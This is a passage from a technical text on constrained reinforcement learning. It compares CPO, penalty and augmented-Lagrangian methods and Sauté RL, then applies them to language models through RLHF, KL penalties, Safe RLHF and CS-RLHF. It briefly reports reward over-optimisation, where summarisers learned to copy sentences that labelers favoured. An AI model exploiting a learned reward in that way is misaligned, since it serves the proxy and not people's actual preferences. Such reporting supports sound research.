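| Cost | CPO's step | Multiplier $\nu$ | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | (0, 1) | 2 | +1 |
| 0.6 above it | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.75 | −0.4 |
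| 1.5 above it | (−1, 0) | None | −2 |

When the cost is at the limit, CPO changes only the parameter that has no effect on cost. When the cost is 0.6 above the limit, CPO gives up some return to get back to the limit in one step. When it is 1.5 above, no permitted step reaches the limit, so CPO switches to a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible, regardless of reward. In all three cases, an agent with a multiplier of zero would start by raising the first parameter, which also raises the cost.

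Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one exact update can overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

$\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. In the paper's experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.995 and $\delta$ was 0.01, so the bound is about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon$ above the limit. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 200. With a limit of 10, the bound exceeds that maximum, and so rules nothing out, once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.034. The bound shows that small enough steps are safe, but it doesn't give a margin that a designer could rely on. The researchers also derive an update that never breaks the limit, by adding to the predicted cost a penalty for moving away from the current policy.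 They rejected it because its steps would be too small when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The bound also assumes that CPO solves the first problem exactly with perfect advantages. In practice, it solves the linear version, with gradients and costs estimated from a batch. CPO then shortens the step until the predicted cost is acceptable, but this check uses the same batch, so it misses sampling errors. Errors that are always in the same direction are worse. If every step adds 5 more cost than the linear model predicts, cost settles 5 above the limit, whereas an ordinary multiplier would keep rising until the excess disappeared. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and added this chance to the cost.

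The CPO experiments used simulated robots that either ran in a circle while staying between two boundaries or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept cost close to the limit in every environment. The comparison algorithm used the same trust region but adjusted a multiplier during training. With it, the four-legged robot on the circle task roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and cost rose sharply. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations by the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its return. The four-legged robot also did badly when the weight on cost was fixed. A weight of 1 led to huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

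CPO did less well in later tests. In the first of these, the Safety Gym comparison, it kept well over half of the excess cost. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms, and CPO's average cost ranged from 52 to 155 on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested CPO on the newer Safety-Gymnasium versions of these tasks, where its average cost was only 25 to 33. The gap between the two studies again suggests that results depend heavily on the implementation and the version of the task.

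CPO is also slower per update than a method built on PPO. It never forms $H^{-1}$, which would be enormous, but it needs an iterative solver to compute products with $H^{-1}$ and then a search for an acceptable step. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduces PCPO, which first takes the best step for the reward and then moves to the nearest policy predicted to meet the limit. PCPO depends on the same approximations as CPO, and in the tests by Dai and colleagues its average cost on the Car button task was 277.

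### Exact penalties

A fixed weight on cost fails on the delivery agent's two routes because it charges for all cost, including the cost that the limit allows. An exact penalty charges only for the excess:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \kappa \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\bigr) .$$

Under suitable conditions, any finite $\kappa$ above the optimal multiplier gives the same solution as the constrained problem. For the delivery agent with a limit of 1, the optimal multiplier is 1. With $\kappa = 2$, always going fast scores $10 - 2 \times 3 = 4$, always going slow scores 6, and going fast a quarter of the time scores 7. The correct mixture is now the only best policy, and it would also be with $\kappa = 20$.

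A finite weight is enough because the penalty has a corner at the limit, so even a tiny violation is penalized at a rate of $\kappa$ per unit. The smooth alternative $\frac{\kappa}{2}\max(0, J_c - d)^2$ is flat there, so it barely penalizes small violations. For the delivery agent, it leaves expected cost at $1 + 1/\kappa$, or 1.1 for a weight of 10. Belouadah and colleagues note that smooth penalties usually match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity.

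Designers may choose a very large $\kappa$ because they don't know the optimal multiplier in advance, but this can cause large swings in the agent's behavior. Suppose the delivery agent adjusts its probability $p$ of going fast by gradient steps of size 0.01. Below the limit, $p$ rises by 0.04 per step. Above it, with $\kappa = 2$, $p$ falls by 0.04, so the agent hovers between 0.24 and 0.28 and earns about 7. With $\kappa = 20$, one step above the limit would lower $p$ by 0.76, so $p$ drops to zero. The agent then takes seven steps to climb back over the limit, and the cycle repeats. Over this cycle, its average return is 6.56 and it uses only 56% of its allowance. Smaller steps would reduce the swings but slow down learning. A large $\kappa$ also multiplies any error in the estimated cost gradient, and a noisy batch mean can switch the whole penalty on or off by mistake.

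P3O, a 2022 algorithm, combines an exact penalty with PPO. In tests by Dai and colleagues, its average cost was within the limit on all eight tasks, but it earned less reward than their own algorithm on all of them. They also tested IPO, which uses a barrier that grows without bound as cost approaches the limit from below. The barrier requires the policy to be feasible at the start and after every update, but a new network often isn't. On the Car button task, IPO's average cost was 60.5 against a limit of 25.

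### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian combines an adjustable multiplier with a quadratic penalty, so the penalty weight can stay moderate:

$$L_\sigma(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\sigma}\Bigl( \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \sigma (J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)^2 - \lambda^2 \Bigr) .$$

The price of an extra unit of cost is $\max(0,\, \lambda + \sigma(J_c - d))$. It rises as soon as cost does, without waiting for the multiplier, and it becomes positive before the agent breaks the limit. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, it starts when cost is 5 below the limit. After each policy update, the multiplier takes on the current price:

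$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \sigma (J_c - d)\bigr) .$$

In the two-route example, suppose this method starts with $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The best policy goes fast half the time, for an expected cost of 2, and the update raises $\lambda$ to 1. The objective is then $7 - \frac{1}{2}(C - 1)^2$ for every mixture, where $C$ is the policy's expected cost. It has a single peak at $C = 1$, the correct answer. The ordinary Lagrangian left all mixtures tied at $\lambda = 1$, but the quadratic term breaks the tie because it depends on the average cost of the whole policy.

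Dai and colleagues built this idea into PPO and called the result augmented proximal policy optimisation, or APPO. It predicts the new policy's cost with the same clipped ratios that PPO uses for reward, so the penalty weakens during an update as the predicted cost falls. They prove that above some finite $\sigma$, the augmented problem has the same feasible optimal policies as the constrained problem it replaces at each update. Near the optimum, they also show that

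$$J_c(\pi_k) - d \approx \frac{\lambda^* - \lambda_k}{\sigma_k}$$

when the constraint is active. An error in the multiplier therefore does less damage when $\sigma$ is large. APPO raises $\sigma$ automatically whenever a measure of the violation exceeds $1/\sigma$.

The penalty per unit of cost resembles the proportional-integral rule, with $\sigma$ serving as both the proportional and the integral gain. Belouadah and colleagues see this as a weakness because raising $\sigma$ for a stronger immediate response also makes the multiplier grow faster, which can bring back the oscillations.

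In the tests by Dai and colleagues, APPO's average cost was within the limit on all eight tasks. Among the algorithms that met the limit, APPO had the highest return or tied for it on seven tasks, and PID control was slightly ahead on the other. But the spread of the results casts doubt on the claim of precise cost control. On the Car button task, average cost was 23.9 with a 95% confidence interval of ±52.3, which is too wide to establish that APPO met the limit of 25.

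The later experiments by Belouadah and colleagues had more mixed results. They measured how many 20,000-step epochs a method took to return to the limit after exceeding it. APPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on eight of nine tasks. On the HalfCheetah running task, it took 3.2 epochs on average, compared with 26.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. But APPO had more violations on four tasks and lower return on three of the five running tasks. The quadratic term seems to shorten violations without reliably making them rarer or raising return.

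### Scaling the correction to the slope

Belouadah and colleagues designed constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO) to account for how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters when correcting a violation. If cost changes steeply, a small step brings it back to the limit and a large one overshoots, but if cost is nearly flat, a small step barely changes it.

If cost exceeds the limit by $e$ and its gradient is $\nabla e$, the shortest step to the limit has length $e / \lVert \nabla e \rVert$, provided that cost is roughly linear over that distance. CSPO aims to cover a fraction $\alpha$ of it. It does so by raising the weight on cost from $\lambda$ to

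$$\lambda + \alpha\, \frac{\max(0,\, e)}{\lVert \nabla e \rVert^2} .$$

Suppose the excess is 10 and $\alpha = 0.3$. If the gradient has length 5, the limit is 2 units away and the extra weight is 0.12. If the gradient has length 0.5, the limit is 20 units away and the extra weight is 12. In both cases, the extra term alone reduces the predicted excess by 3 in a plain gradient step of size 1. An ordinary quadratic penalty tuned to give the same reduction at the steeper point would reduce the predicted excess by only 0.03 at the flatter one.

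The extra term is zero within the limit, so it doesn't change the constrained problem's KKT points, the policies and multipliers that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a solution. The researchers also prove that a simplified version of CSPO approaches such a point, assuming smooth, bounded functions, a capped multiplier and a policy that keeps cost strictly below the limit. Their bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 64. They also show that a small enough gradient step reduces any violation above a threshold, which shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, but none of these guarantees prevents a violation from starting.

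The main claim about CSPO is that it recovers from violations faster. The table gives the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until cost was back within the limit, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 3.1 ± 0.4 | 4.1 ± 0.4 | 7.1 ± 3.1 |
| Point, buttons | 3.7 ± 0.4 | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 5.1 ± 2.1 |
| Car, goals | 4.2 ± 0.6 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 7.2 ± 1.9 |
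| Car, buttons | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 11.8 ± 3.5 |
| Ant | 5.2 ± 1.0 | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 14.0 ± 3.2 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 ± 0.5 | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 9.7 ± 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 ± 3.9 | 3.2 ± 0.8 | 26.3 ± 15.5 |
| Hopper | 2.3 ± 1.0 | 3.0 ± 1.4 | 20.7 ± 15.0 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 5.2 ± 2.1 | 8.7 ± 2.0 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. It also recovered faster than APPO on six tasks, but the lead was clear only for the Point robot, and APPO was more than twice as fast on HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's slower recoveries to its design, which makes it deliberately cautious where the cost is steep. On HalfCheetah, CSPO took 7.5 epochs to recover where the cost was steepest and 4.2 where it was flattest.

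CSPO's cost was within the limit of 25 on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit, though some that broke the limit earned more on the two Car tasks. But on HalfCheetah it earned 2,008, while PID control earned 2,798 and also met the limit. These figures are interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few runs with very high costs could go unnoticed. The researchers argue that CSPO's lead over APPO and PPO-Lagrangian isolates the benefit of scaling by the slope. This doesn't follow, because APPO also differs in how it updates the multiplier and in when its penalty starts.

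CSPO needs only one extra gradient calculation per policy update, but that gradient has to be accurate. If the agent rarely incurs cost, the estimate may be close to zero and the correction very large, so the code caps the correction's scale and smooths it over time. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running. They also tried setting $\alpha$ from the size of the violation, but this did not consistently improve return.

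### Putting the remaining allowance in the state

All the methods described so far limit only expected cost. Sauté RL, the running-balance method by Sootla and colleagues, is designed to keep cost within the limit with probability one, without a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips a day, with a limit of 12 on the day's total cost. If it goes fast on each trip with probability 0.3, its expected cost is 12 and its expected return is 72, but it will exceed the limit on about 35% of days. If the robot can see how much of the limit remains, it can go fast three times and then go slow for the rest of the day. Its return is also 72, and it never exceeds the limit. Unlike in the single-trip example, the stricter limit doesn't reduce the return here, because the robot can spread the allowed cost over many trips.

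Sootla and colleagues implemented the balance as a wrapper around the environment, so almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it without being modified. In theory, the penalty for a negative balance is infinite. If an optimal policy has a finite total penalty, it solves the almost-sure problem. In practice, the penalty has to be a finite number $n$. Sootla and colleagues proved that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as $n$ grows, provided that costs are bounded, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and transition probabilities vary continuously.

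At any finite $n$, a rare violation can still be worth the risk. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point but exceeds the allowance on the last step of one episode in 1,000. A penalty of 200 reduces the average score by only 0.2, so the agent should take the shortcut. Raising $n$ makes such shortcuts less attractive, but it can also make learning unstable. On a double-pendulum task, where the normal cost of a step was between 0 and 1, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of high-cost episodes. At 10,000 and 100,000, some high-cost episodes returned and task performance fell in some episodes, though the differences were small.

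The researchers tested the wrapper with PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data, on a task in which a pendulum swings upright. They ran 100 episodes for each of five seeds. All three wrapped versions stayed within the limit in every episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO each exceeded it in some. The researchers describe the wrapped policies as safe with probability one, but 500 episodes without a violation are also consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

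The wrapper also lets an operator change the limit after training by changing the starting balance. Policies trained with an allowance of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits, apart from some high-cost episodes. Training with a random allowance between 5 and 100 made the policies safer at both limits. A Lagrangian policy doesn't take the balance as an input, so a new limit normally requires more training.

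Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, while the agent is still learning the penalty for exceeding its safety budget. Each constraint also adds an input to the state, so the agent may need more data, and the paper reports no experiments with several constraints at once. In Safety Gym, the agent put safety far ahead of the task in a few episodes, which lowered its average performance.

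### A multiplier for each state

A single multiplier can be too high in safe states and too low in dangerous ones. Feasible actor-critic, by Ma and colleagues, avoids this by using a second network to learn a multiplier for each state, but it tends to oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) attributes the extra instability to that second network.

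The older method raises or lowers the network's weights in proportion to the excess cost in each state, but a weight usually affects many states. Suppose the multiplier is $w$ in a dangerous state and $0.8w$ in a safe one nearby. Expected future cost is 10 above the limit in the first and 5 below it in the second. With a step size of 0.1, the multipliers should change by $+1$ and $-0.5$. The gradient step instead raises $w$ by $0.1 \times (10 - 0.8 \times 5) = 0.6$, so the multipliers change by $+0.6$ and $+0.48$, which increases the penalty in a state that was already safe.

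Once the agent avoids a hazard, it collects less data there, and training on other states can erase the learned penalty that kept it away. The agent may then return to the hazard and have to relearn it.

The proposed remedy, ALaM, has two parts. One is a quadratic penalty for each state, which responds before the multiplier network has caught up. The other is a new way to train that network. ALaM first calculates what the multiplier in each sampled state ought to be,

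$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\bigr) ,$$

where $F(x)$ is the amount by which expected future cost from state $x$ exceeds its limit and $\rho$ is the weight of the quadratic penalty. It then fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression. The first regression step has the same direction as the old update wherever the target is positive, so most of the benefit should come from later steps, which can correct unwanted changes in neighbouring states. The experiments used five small steps for every 200 policy updates.

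The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the sequence of policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the network fits its targets exactly, that each policy update finds the best policy, and that return is concave and cost convex in the policy. The last assumption fails in simple obstacle avoidance. A robot can safely steer left or right around a pillar, but averaging the two actions would send it straight into the pillar. The paper calls this assumption necessary for its argument, so the theorem is better seen as support for the design than as a guarantee for navigation robots.

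The researchers combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. Averaged across tasks, ALaM had the highest normalised return and the lowest cost of the methods compared. The older multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and a version of APPO reduced the oscillation but often lowered return. Replacing the regression with the old gradient update increased oscillation, which is good evidence that the new training method matters. The comparison with P3O is less informative, because all methods had only four million environment steps and P3O cannot reuse old data.

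The trained multipliers also indicate how risky each state is. In a navigation task, the area of high multipliers around each obstacle grew with the robot's speed, as expected if a faster robot needs more room to brake. With the older method, nearly the whole map showed high risk at high speed. ALaM requires an additional network, and its penalties depend on accurate predictions of future cost in every state, including those the agent seldom visits.

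### Choosing a method

The choice of method should start with the type of limit, because no tuning will make a method for expected cost enforce a limit on every episode. For expected cost, a PPO-based method with a proportional or quadratic term is a sensible starting point, since it takes little compute and recovers faster than the plain update. If even one violation during training would be unacceptable, none of these methods is suitable as tested, and the agent needs to train in simulation or with a separate safeguard that can block its actions.

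| Method | Type of limit | Violations during training | Compute and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Expected cost | Frequent and sometimes long | Lowest compute; multiplier step size to tune |
| CPO | Expected cost | Small if predictions are accurate, persistent if they are biased | Highest compute per update; no multiplier to tune |
| Exact penalty (P3O) | Expected cost | Depend on the weight | Low compute; weight must exceed an unknown multiplier but not by too much |
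| APPO | Expected cost | Usually shorter than with PPO-Lagrangian, but not always fewer | Low compute; penalty weight grows automatically |
| CSPO | Expected cost | Shorter than with PPO-Lagrangian and usually fewer | One extra gradient per update; $\alpha$ to tune |
| Sauté RL | Almost-sure limit on an episode's total | No protection | Low compute per update, but possibly more data; penalty $n$ to tune |
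| ALaM | Per-state limit | Fewer than with the older multiplier network | Extra multiplier network and cost critics; several settings to tune |

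## Limits on language models

In the robot benchmarks, the simulator counts unsafe events. No simple program can measure the harm in a written answer, so researchers who want to limit that harm first train a network on human judgments to score it. The rest of the method is similar to the one used for robots. Ordinary language model training also often includes a limit with a weight, although the people who use it rarely describe it that way.

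### Learning a reward from comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and an episode is one complete response. Before reinforcement learning, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then changes which responses the model prefers. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

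$$\sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr) , \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} ,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward model's score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points a 95% chance. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to earn high scores.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 using labelers' choices among four continuations of a story. They used 5,000 of these choices to train the model to write positive and happy text. In 88% of comparisons, labelers asked to judge by that standard preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original model.

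### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for text like the examples people compared. As training raises the scores, the language model starts to write things nobody rated, and some of them score well by mistake. Ziegler and colleagues therefore charged the model for moving away from its starting point:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, the same measure that CPO uses to limit each update. Here it limits the total drift since the start of training. The KL divergence acts as the cost and $\beta$ as its multiplier.

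The penalty also keeps the responses varied. In the story task, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty, rather than the reward, kept the text coherent and on topic.

With a fixed $\beta$, runs that differed only in their seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target $K$ and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

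$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - K}{K},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right) , \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t) .$$

The target KL divergence from the original model, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), was 10 for positive stories and 6 for descriptive ones. At 10 nats, a typical response is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely under the trained model as under the original. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the factor per token is only about 1.5.

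If the KL divergence is 15 nats and the target is 10, the relative excess of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. That is the largest possible increase, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. Because the rule multiplies $\beta$, $\beta$ never reaches zero. $K$ acts as a target, so when the divergence is below $K$, the penalty keeps weakening until the model drifts further from the original. Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller, but the logarithm of $\beta$ adds up past errors, so in the terms used earlier the rule is integral and can overshoot. Implementations in open-source training libraries include OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* and PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*.

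The KL penalty has a useful side effect on the theory. For a given reward and a fixed $\beta$, there is exactly one best policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} .$$

Suppose the delivery agent starts out choosing each of its two routes half the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost, its best policy takes the fast route with odds of $e^{4 - 4\lambda}$ to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ it still takes the fast route half the time, for an expected cost of 2. At $\lambda \approx 1.27$ it does so a quarter of the time, which brings the expected cost to the limit of 1. Without the KL penalty, all mixtures of the two routes were equally good at the correct multiplier, so the agent could swing between them. The penalty makes small changes in $\lambda$ cause only small changes in behaviour and leaves one best policy at the correct multiplier, though a neural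 network may still fail to learn it.

A limit on drift does not make the reward correct. Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarisers, which learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 84% to 96% of comparisons, and the researchers suspected that the labelers were rewarding copying because it is quick to check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more general problem, called over-optimisation, in which the learned reward can keep rising while people's actual preference levels off or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) concludes from earlier experiments that the KL penalty alone does not prevent this.

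### Stopping each reward where it stops working

If a reward is a good guide only up to a point, one can limit the reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small scale in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2 to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's line matched the line a person had written, and a second measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, the researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety.

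When they trained on either reward alone, the stand-in for quality rose and then fell. They call the turning point the reward's proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the turning points found separately. To estimate the best pair, they fitted a surface to the results of ten runs and took its peak.

They then turned the usual objective round. The KL divergence, normally the penalty, became the thing to minimise, and the rewards became the constraints:

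$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \;\text{ for each reward } i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the proxy point. Because these are equalities, a multiplier may be negative. It pushes a reward up when it is below its proxy point and down when it is above. In a second version, each reward only had to reach its proxy point, and the pull towards the original model was the only thing keeping it from going further.

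Both versions scored better on the quality measure than PPO with fixed weights, which the researchers had also chosen after ten trial runs. The equality version finished slightly ahead, perhaps because the other version let the intent reward climb past its proxy point. It also held up better than fixed weights when training ran three times as long, which makes sense because fixed weights tuned for one length of training keep pushing the rewards up afterwards.

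A more direct formulation, which maximised the weighted rewards while keeping each below its proxy point, did worse. The objective pushed the rewards up while the constraints pushed them down, and training became less stable.

The results were sensitive to the choice of thresholds. When they were 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off lower. When they were 10% too high, training neglected the KL objective and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. A designer therefore has to know each proxy point fairly accurately, which requires some access to the true measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues made these points easier to find with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, but the range of workable thresholds in their task was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer. They tested one small model with two rewards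 and no human ratings of the results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model for use as a baseline.

### Safe RLHF: a separate model of harm

In ordinary RLHF, labelers choose the better response overall, so they must weigh helpfulness against harm in their heads. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, and used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the harm.

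The labelers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions made them somewhat more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

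The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm judgments train a cost model $C$, which needs something extra. Rankings determine only differences between scores, so adding 2 to every cost would fit them equally well, and a limit on the cost would mean nothing. The safe and unsafe labels fix the scale. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss to minimise is

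$$-\log \sigma\bigl(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr) ,$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response labeled unsafe and $-1$ for one labeled safe. The first term fits the ranking. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which makes zero the boundary of safety.

Suppose the cost model gives an unsafe response a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The three terms of the loss are then 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. But the safe response now has a cost of 1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe, so its term rises from 0.31 to 1.31 and the total rises to 1.38.

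Dai and colleagues start with the requirement that the cost $C(y, x)$ be at most 0 for every prompt $x$ and every response $y$ that the model might give. They consider this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they require only that the average cost stay at or below a limit $d$. This is a much weaker requirement, since safe responses have negative costs and can offset unsafe ones. A limit below zero adds a margin. They set $d = 0$ in the first round of training and $d = -3$ in the next two.

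The multiplier changes on a logarithmic scale, in proportion to its own size:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{C}_k - d) ,$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs. This keeps $\lambda$ positive without a floor at zero. It also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 0.08 in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only about 0.0008. If a long safe stretch lets $\lambda$ shrink, the penalty responds late when harm returns.

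As in PPO-Lagrangian, the combined objective is divided by $1 + \lambda$. That would also shrink the KL penalty as $\lambda$ grows, just when the model is under the most pressure to change. To avoid this, the researchers gave half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost:

$$\frac{\bigl(R - \tfrac{\beta}{2} k\bigr) - \lambda\bigl(C + \tfrac{\beta}{2} k\bigr)}{1 + \lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1 + \lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\, k ,$$

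where $R$ is the reward model's score and $k$ is the logarithm in the KL penalty. Its weight is then $\beta/2$ whatever the multiplier.

### What three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they collected new judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model again. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the training set.

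On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also found the final model much more helpful than the original. In 2023 this was good evidence that limiting harm need not produce a model that refuses everything. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the multiplier, because each round also brought new prompts, new labels and more training. A tenth of the prompts found by attacking the model went into the evaluation set and the rest were available for training, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

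The comparison with fixed penalties tests the multiplier more directly. The researchers trained models with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Training with the two lowest weights sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and training with the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

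This supports using the multiplier to find a good weight, but it is weaker evidence that no fixed weight could have done as well. With a KL penalty, the best policy for the correct multiplier also solves the constrained problem, so in theory training with the weight fixed at that value should produce the same policy. The gap could mean that the right weight lay between the ones tried, or that changing the weight during training helped PPO find that policy.

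### The case for a fixed penalty

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) reject the adjustable multiplier. They argue that its guarantees cover only the average of the policies produced during training, and that averaging the parameters of a large language model can't be expected to give a sensible result. Their method, CS-RLHF, instead uses the exact penalty described earlier, with a fixed weight $\lambda$ on any amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The cost of a response here is the probability, as estimated by a classifier, that the response is unsafe.

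The standard guarantees for Lagrangian methods rely on averaging over policies. This matters less when a language model's training objective includes a KL penalty, because the correct Lagrange multiplier then gives a single best policy, which meets the limit without averaging. A single limit on the average cost across prompts also needs only one multiplier, rather than one tuned for each prompt.

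Their guarantee is that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy for the penalised objective gets at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This threshold for $\lambda$ is too low by a factor of two when rewards can be negative. Suppose $R_{\max} = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, and a prompt has only two responses. The first has a cost exactly at the limit and a reward of −10. The second exceeds the limit by 0.15 and has a reward of 10. The second has the higher penalised score, $10 - 15 = -5$, even though it exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 200$, its score would fall to −20 and the first response would be preferred.

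The correction is easy, but the guarantee has little bearing on the trained model with or without it. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and the researchers chose a moderate weight by experiment, without reference to $R_{\max}$. They also acknowledge that the limit holds only on average over responses, as in Safe RLHF.

People compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into giving unsafe answers. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, though the paper's abstract gives about 60% for both. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these safety ratings came from CS-RLHF's own cost model.

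These results don't show that the fixed penalty is better, because CS-RLHF also replaced the cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs on 2,500 examples, including jailbreaks, after finding that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming keywords in harmless answers. The new examples alone might explain the gain on jailbreaks. Pandit and colleagues also dropped rankings and used only safe and unsafe labels. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier as the source of cost, it reduced harm much less than their combined model did, so the quality of the labeled examples may matter more than the form of the loss. Isolating the effect of the penalty would require training both methods with the same cost model.

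### Using the multiplier when text is generated

All of these methods change the language model's parameters, so a new limit requires more training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model unchanged and applies the multiplier to its output. The simplest version uses Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda c$.

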